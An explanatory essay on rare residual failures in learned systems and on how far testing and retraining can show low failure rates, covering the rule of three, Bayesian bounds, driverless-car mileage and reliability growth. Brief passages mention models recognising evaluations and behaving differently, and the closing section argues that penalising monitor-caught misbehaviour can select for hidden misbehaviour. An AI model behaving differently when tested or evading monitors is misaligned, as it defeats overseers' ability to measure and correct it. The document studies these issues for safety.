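# Rare failures that remain in safety-critical learned systems, and how far training can reduce them

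## Rare failures that remain after training, and the question they raise

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. The language models behind chatbots are learned systems, and so is much of the software that steers driverless cars. These systems sometimes fail dangerously. Their developers often respond with more training, which can make a failure far rarer even when nobody knows what caused it. If more training cuts a dangerous failure from one use in a hundred to one in a million, but its cause is still unknown, is the system safe enough?

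Most of these systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training compares the network's output on an example with the wanted output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions the network can do the task, without anyone having written down how. A language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and developers then correct it by further training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests that the model handled badly, write good answers, and train the model to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, people or a second model score them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's InstructGPT combined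 the two methods in 2022. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial training as a search for the inputs on which the model does worst, followed by training on those inputs. All these methods require developers to recognise a bad output, but not to know what produced it.

Failures that still occur after training, at a lower rate, are called residual failures. They persist partly because training minimises the average error. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a model can do well on this average and still produce highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs. An input that appears once in a million examples contributes about a millionth of its error to the average, so even a terrible answer to it barely changes the weights. Adversarial training is meant to compensate for this by adding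 bad cases to the training data, but it can only use the cases that its search finds.

### What a failure rate measures

A failure rate is how often a system fails per unit of use: per flight hour, mile, task or query. For a protection system that acts only rarely, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor, hours of quiet running reveal little, and engineers use the probability of failure on demand instead, the chance that the system fails when it is called upon. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sets out how such a probability comes about. Slightly widened to cover language models, the formula is

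p = Σ P(x) · q(x)

Here x ranges over all the situations the system may encounter, P(x) is the share of use that occurs in situation x, and q(x) is the probability that the system fails in that situation. In Zhao's version, q(x) is either 0 or 1 because a conventional program always gives the same response to the same input. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so q(x) can also be between 0 and 1.

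Together, the shares P(x) form the operational profile, which describes the situations a system encounters in use and how often each occurs. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) traces the idea to work by Musa in 1993. The profile matters because a system's failure rate is defined only for a given profile.

An experiment in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks it is given. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, read web pages of the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for nine substances, ten times each. It failed in 0 of 20 runs on the two substances with a single hazard statement, and in 30 of 70 runs on the seven with several. A user with one-fifth easy substances and four-fifths harder ones would see a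 failure rate of about 34%. With the proportions reversed, the same model would fail about 9% of the time. Nine hand-picked substances are far too few to show how the model does on chemicals in general, but larger models show the same dependence. Zhao cites GPT-4o scores of 90.9% and 55.2% on two sets of reading-comprehension questions, so its overall score depends heavily on how many questions of each kind a user asks.

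### Random and systematic failures

Pumps and relays have random failures, which come from wear or chance in hardware, and an engineer can measure the rate by running many similar parts until some break. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, which means they come from a flaw in design or learned behaviour and recur whenever their triggering conditions recur. For example, a calendar program that mishandles 29 February will fail on every 29 February and on no other day, and so will every copy of it. This failure has a rate of one day in 1,461, which is how often the trigger occurs. As Zhao explains, the uncertainty about software lies in which inputs trigger a failure and which inputs will arrive.

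The failures of learned systems are systematic in this sense, even where they look like chance. The 30 failed runs of Qwen2.5-VL-3B involved three substances, and the model failed on those three every time. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a second model in the experiment, failed in 7 runs, all on one substance, where it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly from the same page. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study failures of this second kind, in which the prompt stays fixed and only the random choice of words determines whether the model fails. Even then, the weights determine the probability of failure, so every copy of the model is equally likely to fail on the same input.

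The mechanism of a failure is the causal explanation of what triggers it, what happens inside the system, and why harm follows. Tunctürk and colleagues know which three substances the small model got wrong, and that each wrong answer left out a hazard statement. Without knowing why the model drops a statement on those pages but reads the other pages correctly, nobody can say which untested substances it would also get wrong.

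### Scale and severity

If a model fails once per million uses, a person who asks it ten questions a day would meet a failure about once in 270 years, but a service with a billion uses a day would produce a thousand failures daily. That volume is realistic. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) puts the number of active users at 1.2 billion. At the old rate of one in a hundred, a billion uses would have produced ten million failures a day, so the training has achieved a great deal, though that may not reassure the people who meet the remaining thousand.

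How much the remaining failures matter depends on their consequences. A thousand clumsy sentences would matter to hardly anyone. Yang and colleagues consider cases where a single failure does lasting damage, such as an AI agent deleting a company's working database or making an irreversible payment. The usual way to weigh frequency and harm together is to multiply them. A failure that is a thousand times rarer than another but ten thousand times worse carries ten times the expected harm. Training could therefore remove 99 of every 100 failures and still leave most of the risk, if the remaining failure is a fatal one.

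Zhao cites a study of older software by Adams, in which about a third of the faults observed in nine large IBM products each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. It therefore makes sense to repair the five-year fault and leave the 5,000-year faults alone, as long as they all do roughly equal damage.

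### Three claims about a lower rate

A developer who reports that training has cut a failure rate to one in a million may mean that the measured rate fell, that the true rate in current use fell, or that the rate will stay low when the use, the users or the model change. People easily mistake one of these claims for another, but each needs different evidence.

The measured rate is the number of failures that a judge counts on a set of tests. It can fall while the failure remains as common in actual use, because the training may have covered the test cases or the judge may overlook the subtler failures that remain. Some models can also distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and behave differently in the two, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is probably being tested "evaluation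 awareness", and it can make good test results a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. Data may also be too scarce to measure a rare failure, since it takes millions of trials to show a rate of one in a million.

A developer needs evidence from present use, or from tests that closely resemble it, to learn the true failure rate in that use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company then built new tests from those failures and found that better results on them were associated with safer behaviour in production. This suggests that the measured and true rates can fall together when the tests come from real incidents. However, OpenAI gives no rates in the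 post, and evidence of safer behaviour is much weaker than evidence of a rate as low as one failure in a million.

Failures in live use are hard to find. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used models to search past ChatGPT conversations for those in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. The method finds problems that nobody had thought to test for, but it cannot measure the true failure rate because it misses failures that leave the user content.

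The most ambitious claim is that the rate will stay low, and the formula above shows two ways it can be false. One is that the profile P(x) can change while the model stays the same. New users bring new tasks, or just new phrasings. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao cites, found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Attackers are the extreme case, because an ordinary user hits a bad input once in a million tries, while an attacker who has found it can send it every time and see a failure rate close to one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent commercial models.

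The model can change too, which alters q(x). Companies routinely train a finished model further for use in law, medicine or another field. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that even harmless training of this sort can erode safety behaviour, because it rewards doing the task without rewarding the model for keeping the earlier corrections. A failure rate measured before such an update applies only to the old model, so the developer has to measure it again.

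### Whether a low enough rate is sufficient

On one view, risk is frequency times harm, so a low enough failure rate suffices whatever the cause. Yang and colleagues write that safe deployment depends on how often catastrophic events might occur, not on whether they can. No complex machine is free of failure, and aviation accepts even catastrophic failure conditions if they are rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Holders of this view can add that a representative test counts failures from every cause that operates in the tested use, including causes nobody has imagined, whereas an explanation covers one cause and may be wrong. Zhao compares such a test with a driving examination, which ends in a decision about the candidate's driving. The examiner doesn't need to know how the candidate's brain works. Holding back a system until someone can explain its dangerous mistake also loses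 lives or money if the system makes that mistake once in a million times and people now doing the same job make it once in ten thousand.

The opposing view is that one cannot know that a failure rate is low, or will stay low, without knowing the mechanism. Suppose two models each fail once in a million uses. The first has the same small chance of failing on every request. The second fails only on a single trigger, but always fails on it, and the trigger currently comes up once in a million uses. A test that samples ordinary use would give the same rate for both. Then a new product makes the trigger a thousand times more common. At a billion uses a day, the first model still fails about a thousand times a day, while the second goes from a thousand failures a day to a million. Predicting that increase requires knowing the trigger as well as the rate. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*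 (2026), a study of safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, draws a similar lesson from operating experience, that a successful history "cannot by itself establish the absence of latent failures".

How much understanding this view requires is debatable. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that nobody can justify deploying or withholding an advanced AI system without sufficiently understanding the decision, the system in its surroundings and the safety argument. They allow simplifications that are true enough for the purpose. This standard requires much less than a full account of what billions of weights do, which may never be available. They tried their method on two scenarios but did not measure whether decisions improved, so the trial supports the standard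 as reasonable but does not show that meeting it prevents failures.

Those who defend relying on the failure rate can reply to the hidden-trigger example that operators can watch the system in use, measure the rate again after every change, and withdraw the system when failures rise. This seems workable for failures that are visible and survivable, and it is often cheaper than research into causes. It is much weaker where the first failure is already a disaster, because operators get no warning before the harm occurs.

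## How much failure-free operation proves a low failure rate

When a single failure would be a disaster, developers need evidence of safety before release. The best result they can get is a long test with no failures, and the length of that test limits how low a failure rate they can claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not affect the others. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at the p for which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

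(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n trials can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure probability would pass the test less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates both versions for IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. To claim less than one failure in a thousand demands, a tester needs 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence and 4,600 for 99%.

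Showing that a system fails at most once in a million trials takes three million trials without a failure. A chatbot with a billion uses a day reaches that number in about four minutes, but someone still has to establish that none of the answers was a failure. For a machine that runs continuously, the test is measured in hours instead of trials. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, a single unit would have to run for three billion hours without failing, which is about 340,000 years. A fleet of a thousand identical units would need 340 years, and a fleet of a million would need four months.

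### Testing life-critical software as a black box

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, studied this problem at NASA's Langley Research Center for software such as flight controls. They first considered black-box testing, in which the tester checks the program's outputs for given inputs without looking at its internal structure. Their example system must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure must be at least ten billion hours. If the system exactly meets this requirement, the expected wait for the first failure is as follows.

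| Units on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought that a tester could rarely afford more than ten.

A test that ends at the first failure is also poor at telling good systems from bad ones. If its designer sets it to reject a good system only 5% of the time, it will accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of accepting the worse system to about 1%, but the test then takes 342 years even with 10,000 units.

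Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a flight contains a huge number of chances to fail. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer, and if each test takes a tenth of a second, a tester could reach the same standard in 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli expected this to help little with real-time control, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone must also decide whether each output is correct. Language models are closer to the exception, because developers can run many copies at once, much faster than any one person would use them. Testing them is therefore limited more by judging the outputs than by the time needed to produce them.

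For flight controls, the authors saw two options: accept a much less demanding requirement or stop trying to prove the failure rate by experiment. They rejected the shortcut of combining several separately written programs because the calculation works only if the programs fail independently. Some newer estimators need fewer samples than simply counting failures, but they require further assumptions.

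### Why an equal further period is an even bet

The rule of three bounds the failure rate, but an aircraft passenger would rather know the chance that the aircraft will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that chance in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives.

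Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour, and assume it stays constant. The chance of running t hours without a failure is then e^(−λt). Before the test, the observer considers every value of λ equally plausible, which statisticians call a flat prior. By Bayes' theorem, the observer's belief after t clean hours is proportional to the prior multiplied by the chance of what happened, so it is proportional to e^(−λt). Scaling this curve so that its total is 1 gives t · e^(−λt). For any given λ, the chance of surviving s more hours is e^(−λs). Averaging that chance over the observer's belief about λ gives

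∫ t · e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. If s equals t, the answer is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore make it an even bet that the next thousand will be clean too, and leave only about one chance in a thousand of a clean million. Anyone who wants a 99% chance of a clean year needs 99 clean years first. The same belief curve has 95% of its weight below λ = 3/t, so it also reproduces the rule of three.

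The paper acknowledges that a flat prior is unrealistic, because it treats a thousand failures an hour as no less plausible than one failure in a thousand hours. It therefore also considers an observer who already has some belief about the system's reliability. This observer wants a 50% chance that the system will last a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. In the paper's example, the observer must start at about 46% to reach 50%, so the test adds only about four percentage points.

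In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after twenty years and held to their basic message. But cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so they thought more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the oracle, the means of deciding whether each output is right. They also corrected readers who believed they had set a fixed limit on what testing can support, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. This matters for learned systems, because testing can support a much stronger claim about a fast, cheap system whose output is easy to check than about a flight computer.

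### What prior knowledge can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and a well-founded prior can replace a lot of testing. However, few experts can say how plausible they find every possible failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask the expert for a single statement about the failure rate and assume the worst about everything else. This approach is called conservative Bayesian inference.

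Say the expert is 99% sure that a protection system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005. The worst belief that fits this statement puts the whole 99% exactly at 0.0005 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495

Nearly all of that failure probability comes from the 1% of doubt. On opinion alone, an expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the failure probability is no higher than one in 10,000 to justify using a figure of one in 1,000.

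Failure-free testing quickly lowers the worst-case chance of failure, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one demand. Any remaining doubt must lie in failure probabilities that are consistent with a clean record. Bishop and colleagues prove which distribution of that doubt is worst, and after 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls from 0.010495 to 0.000573. An observer with a flat prior would put that chance at 1 in 52 after the same 50 demands, or about 0.019, which is more than thirty times higher.

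The chance of failure cannot fall below 0.0005, however many failure-free demands follow, because the worst case keeps the expert's 99% probability at that value. It can fall further if the expert also gives some probability to the system having no faults. If 90 of the 99 percentage points are for a fault-free system, then by the paper's formula about 400 failure-free demands bring the chance of failure below 0.00005. With a flat prior, this would take about 20,000 demands.

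The difficulty is justifying such a belief. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could plausibly believe that a very simple program, with some formal proof of its correctness, is completely right. They find it harder to imagine good grounds for believing that a complex program is certainly flawed but fails extremely rarely. A developer's track record gives only limited support. If a method has produced n highly reliable products out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short, and it takes 98 successes in a row to reach 99%. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments on whether compliance with standards that engineers had relied on for decades justifies confidence that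 software is free of faults.

Hardly anyone could claim that a network with billions of weights has no faults. A narrower claim may be defensible, such as that one particular failure cannot recur because its cause is gone. That would strengthen only the prior belief that this failure won't occur, and evidence about all other failures would still have to come from testing.

### How far a driverless car must drive

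The best-known application of these calculations to learned systems is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as their benchmark. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

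To show that the cars are better than people takes much longer, because enough deaths must occur to distinguish two similar rates. If H is the human death rate per mile and λ the assumed rate of the cars, the required distance is

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Showing that cars are 20% safer than people takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so showing an advantage of only 5% takes 215 billion miles. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

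*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this and similar estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This has little effect on RAND's main results, because the 275 million miles come from the binomial formula behind the rule of three, and the 11 billion miles would include about a hundred expected deaths, enough for the normal distribution to work well.

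Kalra and Paddock called it impossible to drive such distances before release, and developers have instead covered them while carrying paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026) quotes Alphabet's chief executive as saying that the total had passed 300 million by late October. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its March and June counts, more than twice what RAND's hypothetical fleet would drive in a year. At Waymo's pace, 11 billion miles would take over fifty years, though a growing fleet would need less time.

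Distance alone is not enough for the comparison, because the 275 million miles suffice only if nobody dies, and because the RAND benchmark covers every kind of American road while Waymo's analysis covers five metropolitan areas. Waymo's strongest evidence therefore concerns injuries. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. Kalra and Paddock expected injuries to be easier to measure than deaths, and they were right for a difference this large.

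### What retraining does to the evidence

Further training changes the model, so failure-free hours recorded before it are evidence about the old version. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem for conventional software in 1993. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. They thought the only way to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time without seeing the repair cause a failure.

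Littlewood and Wright studied how long the next test must be after a failure has ended the previous one and developers have made their repair. Even restarting the count from zero may be too lenient, because the failure showed that the developers' methods let one dangerous fault through, and they may have done so again.

A developer who wants to keep the old evidence has to argue that the change did no harm. The argument takes a simple form:

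p(new) ≤ p(old) + d

Here d is the probability, in ordinary use, that the old model would have responded safely and the new one fails. Suppose the old model passed three million trials, so p(old) is below one in a million. To show that d is equally small, the developer needs about three million trials of the new model on the same kinds of input, as many as a fresh test would take. The comparison can still take less work, because nobody has to judge cases where both models do exactly the same thing. This works well for a program that decides whether to brake, but badly for a language model, which rarely words an answer the same way twice.

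Programmers who repair conventional software can sometimes keep their earlier test results by showing that the changed lines never run in most situations. Further training usually gives no such guarantee, because the model may use the adjusted weights on every input. Developers can instead leave the weights unchanged and add a filter that can only block outputs. The earlier tests still count if blocking is always safe. A chatbot can often refuse a request safely, but a car can't safely block its own steering commands.

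Frequent updates make the shortage of evidence worse. If a fleet drove 50 million miles a quarter and received new software each quarter, a quarter without any deaths would show only that the current version causes fewer than six deaths per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the human rate in RAND's comparison. Pooling the quarters would lower the limit, but only on the assumption that the updates did not make the software less safe.

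### When the trials are not independent or the use changes

The rule of three assumes that each trial is independent and that the system has the same chance of failing every time. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022), Ladkin answers critics who call this way of modelling software flawed by arguing that their examples violate the model's conditions. This defends the mathematics, but a tester still has to show that a particular system meets those conditions.

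In some systems, successive trials are nearly independent. A reactor's protection software returns to the same starting state after each demand, so one demand has no effect on the next. A chatbot with fixed weights is similar if every conversation begins afresh. Independence is much harder to establish for an operating system, because what it does at any moment depends on everything since it was switched on. A single trial is therefore the whole run from start-up to shut-down, and hardly any such run ever recurs exactly. Ladkin considers it close to impossible to establish that an operating system fails less than once in ten million hours, even for an imagined client with 100 million failure-free hours, which is apparently more than enough. IEC 61508 nevertheless recommends the method for operating systems. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015)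 calls this guidance sparse and sometimes misleading.

An AI agent that takes a thousand steps to complete one task raises the same difficulty. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so a million failure-free steps may amount to only a thousand independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then rise from three in a million to three in a thousand.

Large fleets accumulate hours quickly, but under similar conditions. If a thousand calendar programs ran without failure throughout 2025, they would accumulate about nine million hours, but none of those hours would test how the programs handle 29 February, when all thousand might fail together.

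The operational profile also has to stay the same. Ladkin's example of a hidden trigger is a combination of inputs that switches software into a maintenance mode, in which its normal safety function stops working. Records of past use usually won't contain that combination. If one request in 10,000 is of a kind absent from the tests, the failure rate could be as high as one in 10,000, whatever the tests showed. That is a hundred times too high for a claim of one failure in a million requests.

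Testers cannot always tell which conditions matter. Ladkin describes software that was designed not to depend on satellite navigation signals. When assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

A clean record is evidence of a low failure rate only if the judge can detect failures. If the judge catches one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean trials rises from 3/n to 30/n. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, the trials give no bound on how often it happens.

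## What repeated correction does to the failures that remain

Most systems fail at some point during a long test. The developers usually correct the fault and resume testing with a somewhat better system. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate "reliability growth". Since the early 1970s statisticians have built models to predict how far the rate will fall, and American defence planners use such models to draw up test plans, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes.

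### An upper limit on the remaining rate

Suppose a program contains N faults, and fault i causes failures at a rate of λᵢ per hour. The developers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. Fault i then has a chance of e^(−λᵢt) of surviving t hours of use, so on average it contributes λᵢ · e^(−λᵢt) to the failure rate after that time. Adding up all the faults gives

λ(t) = Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢt)

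The rate at which each fault causes failures is unknown, but Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* shows that there is still a useful limit on the failure rate to expect after time t. A fault that causes frequent failures has almost certainly been removed by then, while one that causes very rare failures adds little to the rate even if it remains. The fault that adds the most lies in between, as the figures for 10,000 hours of use illustrate.

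| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it survives 10,000 hours | Average contribution afterwards, in failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 36.8 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9.0 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1.0 |

To find the maximum, differentiate λ · e^(−λt) with respect to λ and set the result to zero. The answer is λ = 1/t, where the contribution equals 1/(e·t), with e ≈ 2.718. No fault can contribute more than that, so N faults together satisfy

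λ(t) ≤ N/(e·t)

For 100 faults and 10,000 hours, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), which is about 0.0037 failures per hour, or one failure in about 272 hours.

A program reaches this limit only if all its faults have the worst possible rate. If the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the limit is about four times too pessimistic. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several sets of failure records. In a set of experimental programs with 31 known faults, most times between failures were longer than the limit required. Telephone exchange equipment sometimes did more than ten times better than its limit, but came closer to it when the makers installed new exchanges, whose different patterns of use may have triggered previously unseen faults.

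The limit falls only in inverse proportion to the time in use. For a program with 100 faults, it takes 37 billion hours to reach one failure in a billion hours, which is more than four million years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli reached a similar result from records of real repairs. Over six successive versions of one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077. They assumed that each further repair would continue to divide it by about four. The program would then meet their flight-control requirement after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. For five other programs, the time needed to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

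### Faults that hardly ever show

How much these unfound faults matter depends on how often they cause failures. The best-known data come from the study that Zhao cites, in which Edward Adams of IBM traced customers' failure reports from 1975 to 1980 to their causes. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints the full distribution, averaged here over nine products.

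| Average running time before the fault causes a failure | Share of faults | Share of the failures that a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest classes hold 62% of the faults but cause less than 3% of the failures. The two most frequent classes hold 1.4% of the faults and cause more than half. This is how software with thousands of faults can run reliably, as Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, explains. (He puts more than 60% of the faults at 5,000 years, which matches the table only if the two rarest classes are taken together.)

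Repair works well on a distribution like this one. According to the growth formula, if IBM had removed every fault at its first failure, 50 years of combined use (fifty customers for a year each, for example) would have cut the failure rate by 82%. Ten times as much use would have brought the reduction to 96%. Each further improvement requires far more use than the last, which Littlewood calls a law of diminishing returns.

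The rarest third of the faults, the 5,000-year faults, causes under 1% of the failures. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, concluded from the same data that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of a program's failures, because it cannot reach the 5,000-year faults. Missing these faults matters much less than he suggests, provided that rare failures are no more harmful than common ones.

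Nine products from the 1970s are also limited evidence for a general law. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion among safety engineers, one contributor called the data set tiny but said it was one of the few public ones that record how much customers used the software.

### When rare situations carry most of the risk

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has long worked on driverless car safety, doubts that driving resembles IBM's software. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) compares two imaginary fleets. Both start with one dangerous surprise per million miles and drive a billion test miles while their developers fix the problems that appear.

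The first fleet has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion test miles it meets each one about ten times, so the developers can find and fix them all. The second fleet has 100,000, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, and it meets only about 1% of them in the same test. After the developers fix those, the second fleet averages 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of one million.

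The growth formula gives the same result. It puts the second fleet's failure rate at 100,000 × 10⁻¹¹ × e^(−0.01), which is 99% of the starting rate, and halving the rate would take 69 billion miles. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit still holds but is too loose to be useful here, because it allows one failure every 27,000 miles, much worse than the fleet's starting rate. They also note that with infinitely many, infinitely rare faults, finding and fixing them would never change the failure rate.

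Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the rare events are so numerous that together they make up much of the total. Simulated driving does not remove the problem, because engineers have to think of a situation before they can simulate it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn that if engineers keep rerunning the same simulations until the car passes, they have shown only that the car is free of the faults those simulations can find.

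Whether driving has a tail this heavy is an open question, and Koopman's slide on it has a question mark. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman supports the idea with examples. A car must treat a stop sign on a post differently from one held by a road worker, who may turn it round at any moment. The sign, the pole and the person are all familiar, but the car has to respond to their combination. Ordinary things can combine in a vast number of ways, so a heavy tail is plausible, but examples cannot show how much of the risk lies in it. Measuring that would require a record of how often each kind of failure occurs. Koopman thinks developers need only catch enough rare situations for people to accept the remaining risk, and that driverless taxis are easily a decade away from this, if they can get there at all.

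### When the repair is further training

The growth model was made for programs that people write and repair by hand. It assumes that the use stays the same, that developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. Further training can break all of these assumptions. It also isn't clear what N, the number of faults, should be for a neural network. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in an ordinary program from its length. Littlewood gives about one fault per thousand lines for very good software and about thirty for commercial software. Engineers can't tell what a neural network has learned from the few lines of code that run it, so there is no comparable way to estimate N.

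A correction may also fail. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit rises to N·d/(e·t) if a fault has to cause d failures before developers manage to remove it. If a behaviour typically disappears only after the fifth round of training, the limit is five times as high. A fault that training never removes keeps causing failures at its original rate. Koopman reports that retraining a driverless car on a situation it handled badly sometimes doesn't help. He suspects that this is a weakness of end-to-end learning, in which a single network handles everything from the camera image to the steering.

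Corrections can also create new faults, which is already common in conventional software. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that attempts to fix earlier failures had introduced most of the failures he traced. In the growth model, a fault that arrives with a repair at time s can contribute at most 1/(e·(t − s)) to the failure rate by time t, so one bad repair makes little difference in the long run. In Bishop and Bloomfield's experimental programs, a faulty repair caused one failure far earlier than the limit allowed, but had little effect on later reliability. Frequent retraining is a harder case because, if every update could replace the old faults with new ones, only the time since the last update would count.

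However, training can generalise, which gives it a large advantage over repairing one case at a time. Training a network on one unusual road sign may also improve its performance on thousands of similar signs that were not in its training data, while a rule that a programmer adds for that sign fixes only that case.

Suppose the 100,000 surprises in Koopman's second fleet fall into 100 families of 1,000, and that training on any one member corrects the whole family. Each surprise still occurs once in 100 billion miles, but some member of a given family occurs once in 100 million miles. The second fleet can then be corrected as quickly as the first, and a billion miles are enough to find a member of nearly every family. If the families had only 100 members each, the same billion miles would still remove 63% of the risk, compared with 1% if training on one surprise corrected no others.

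The case for relying on training therefore depends on how large these families of failures are, and on whether training corrects a whole family or only the failures that resemble the training examples. Experiments have found both broad improvement and improvement limited to the kind of task used in training.

### Penalties as a form of selection

In the growth model, a fault stays the same until someone sees it, and correction affects whether the fault exists but not how visible it is. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg (2026) argues that training can also change how visible a fault is. He treats each correction as natural selection acting on a model's behaviour. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. If a monitor catches some kinds of misbehaviour more often than others, and the developer penalises what it catches, the kinds it misses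 have an advantage.

He acknowledges that the comparison with evolution is imperfect. Genetic mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organism, whereas training pushes the weights towards higher reward. A penalty could therefore produce behaviour that the monitor misses, even if there was hardly any such behaviour before.

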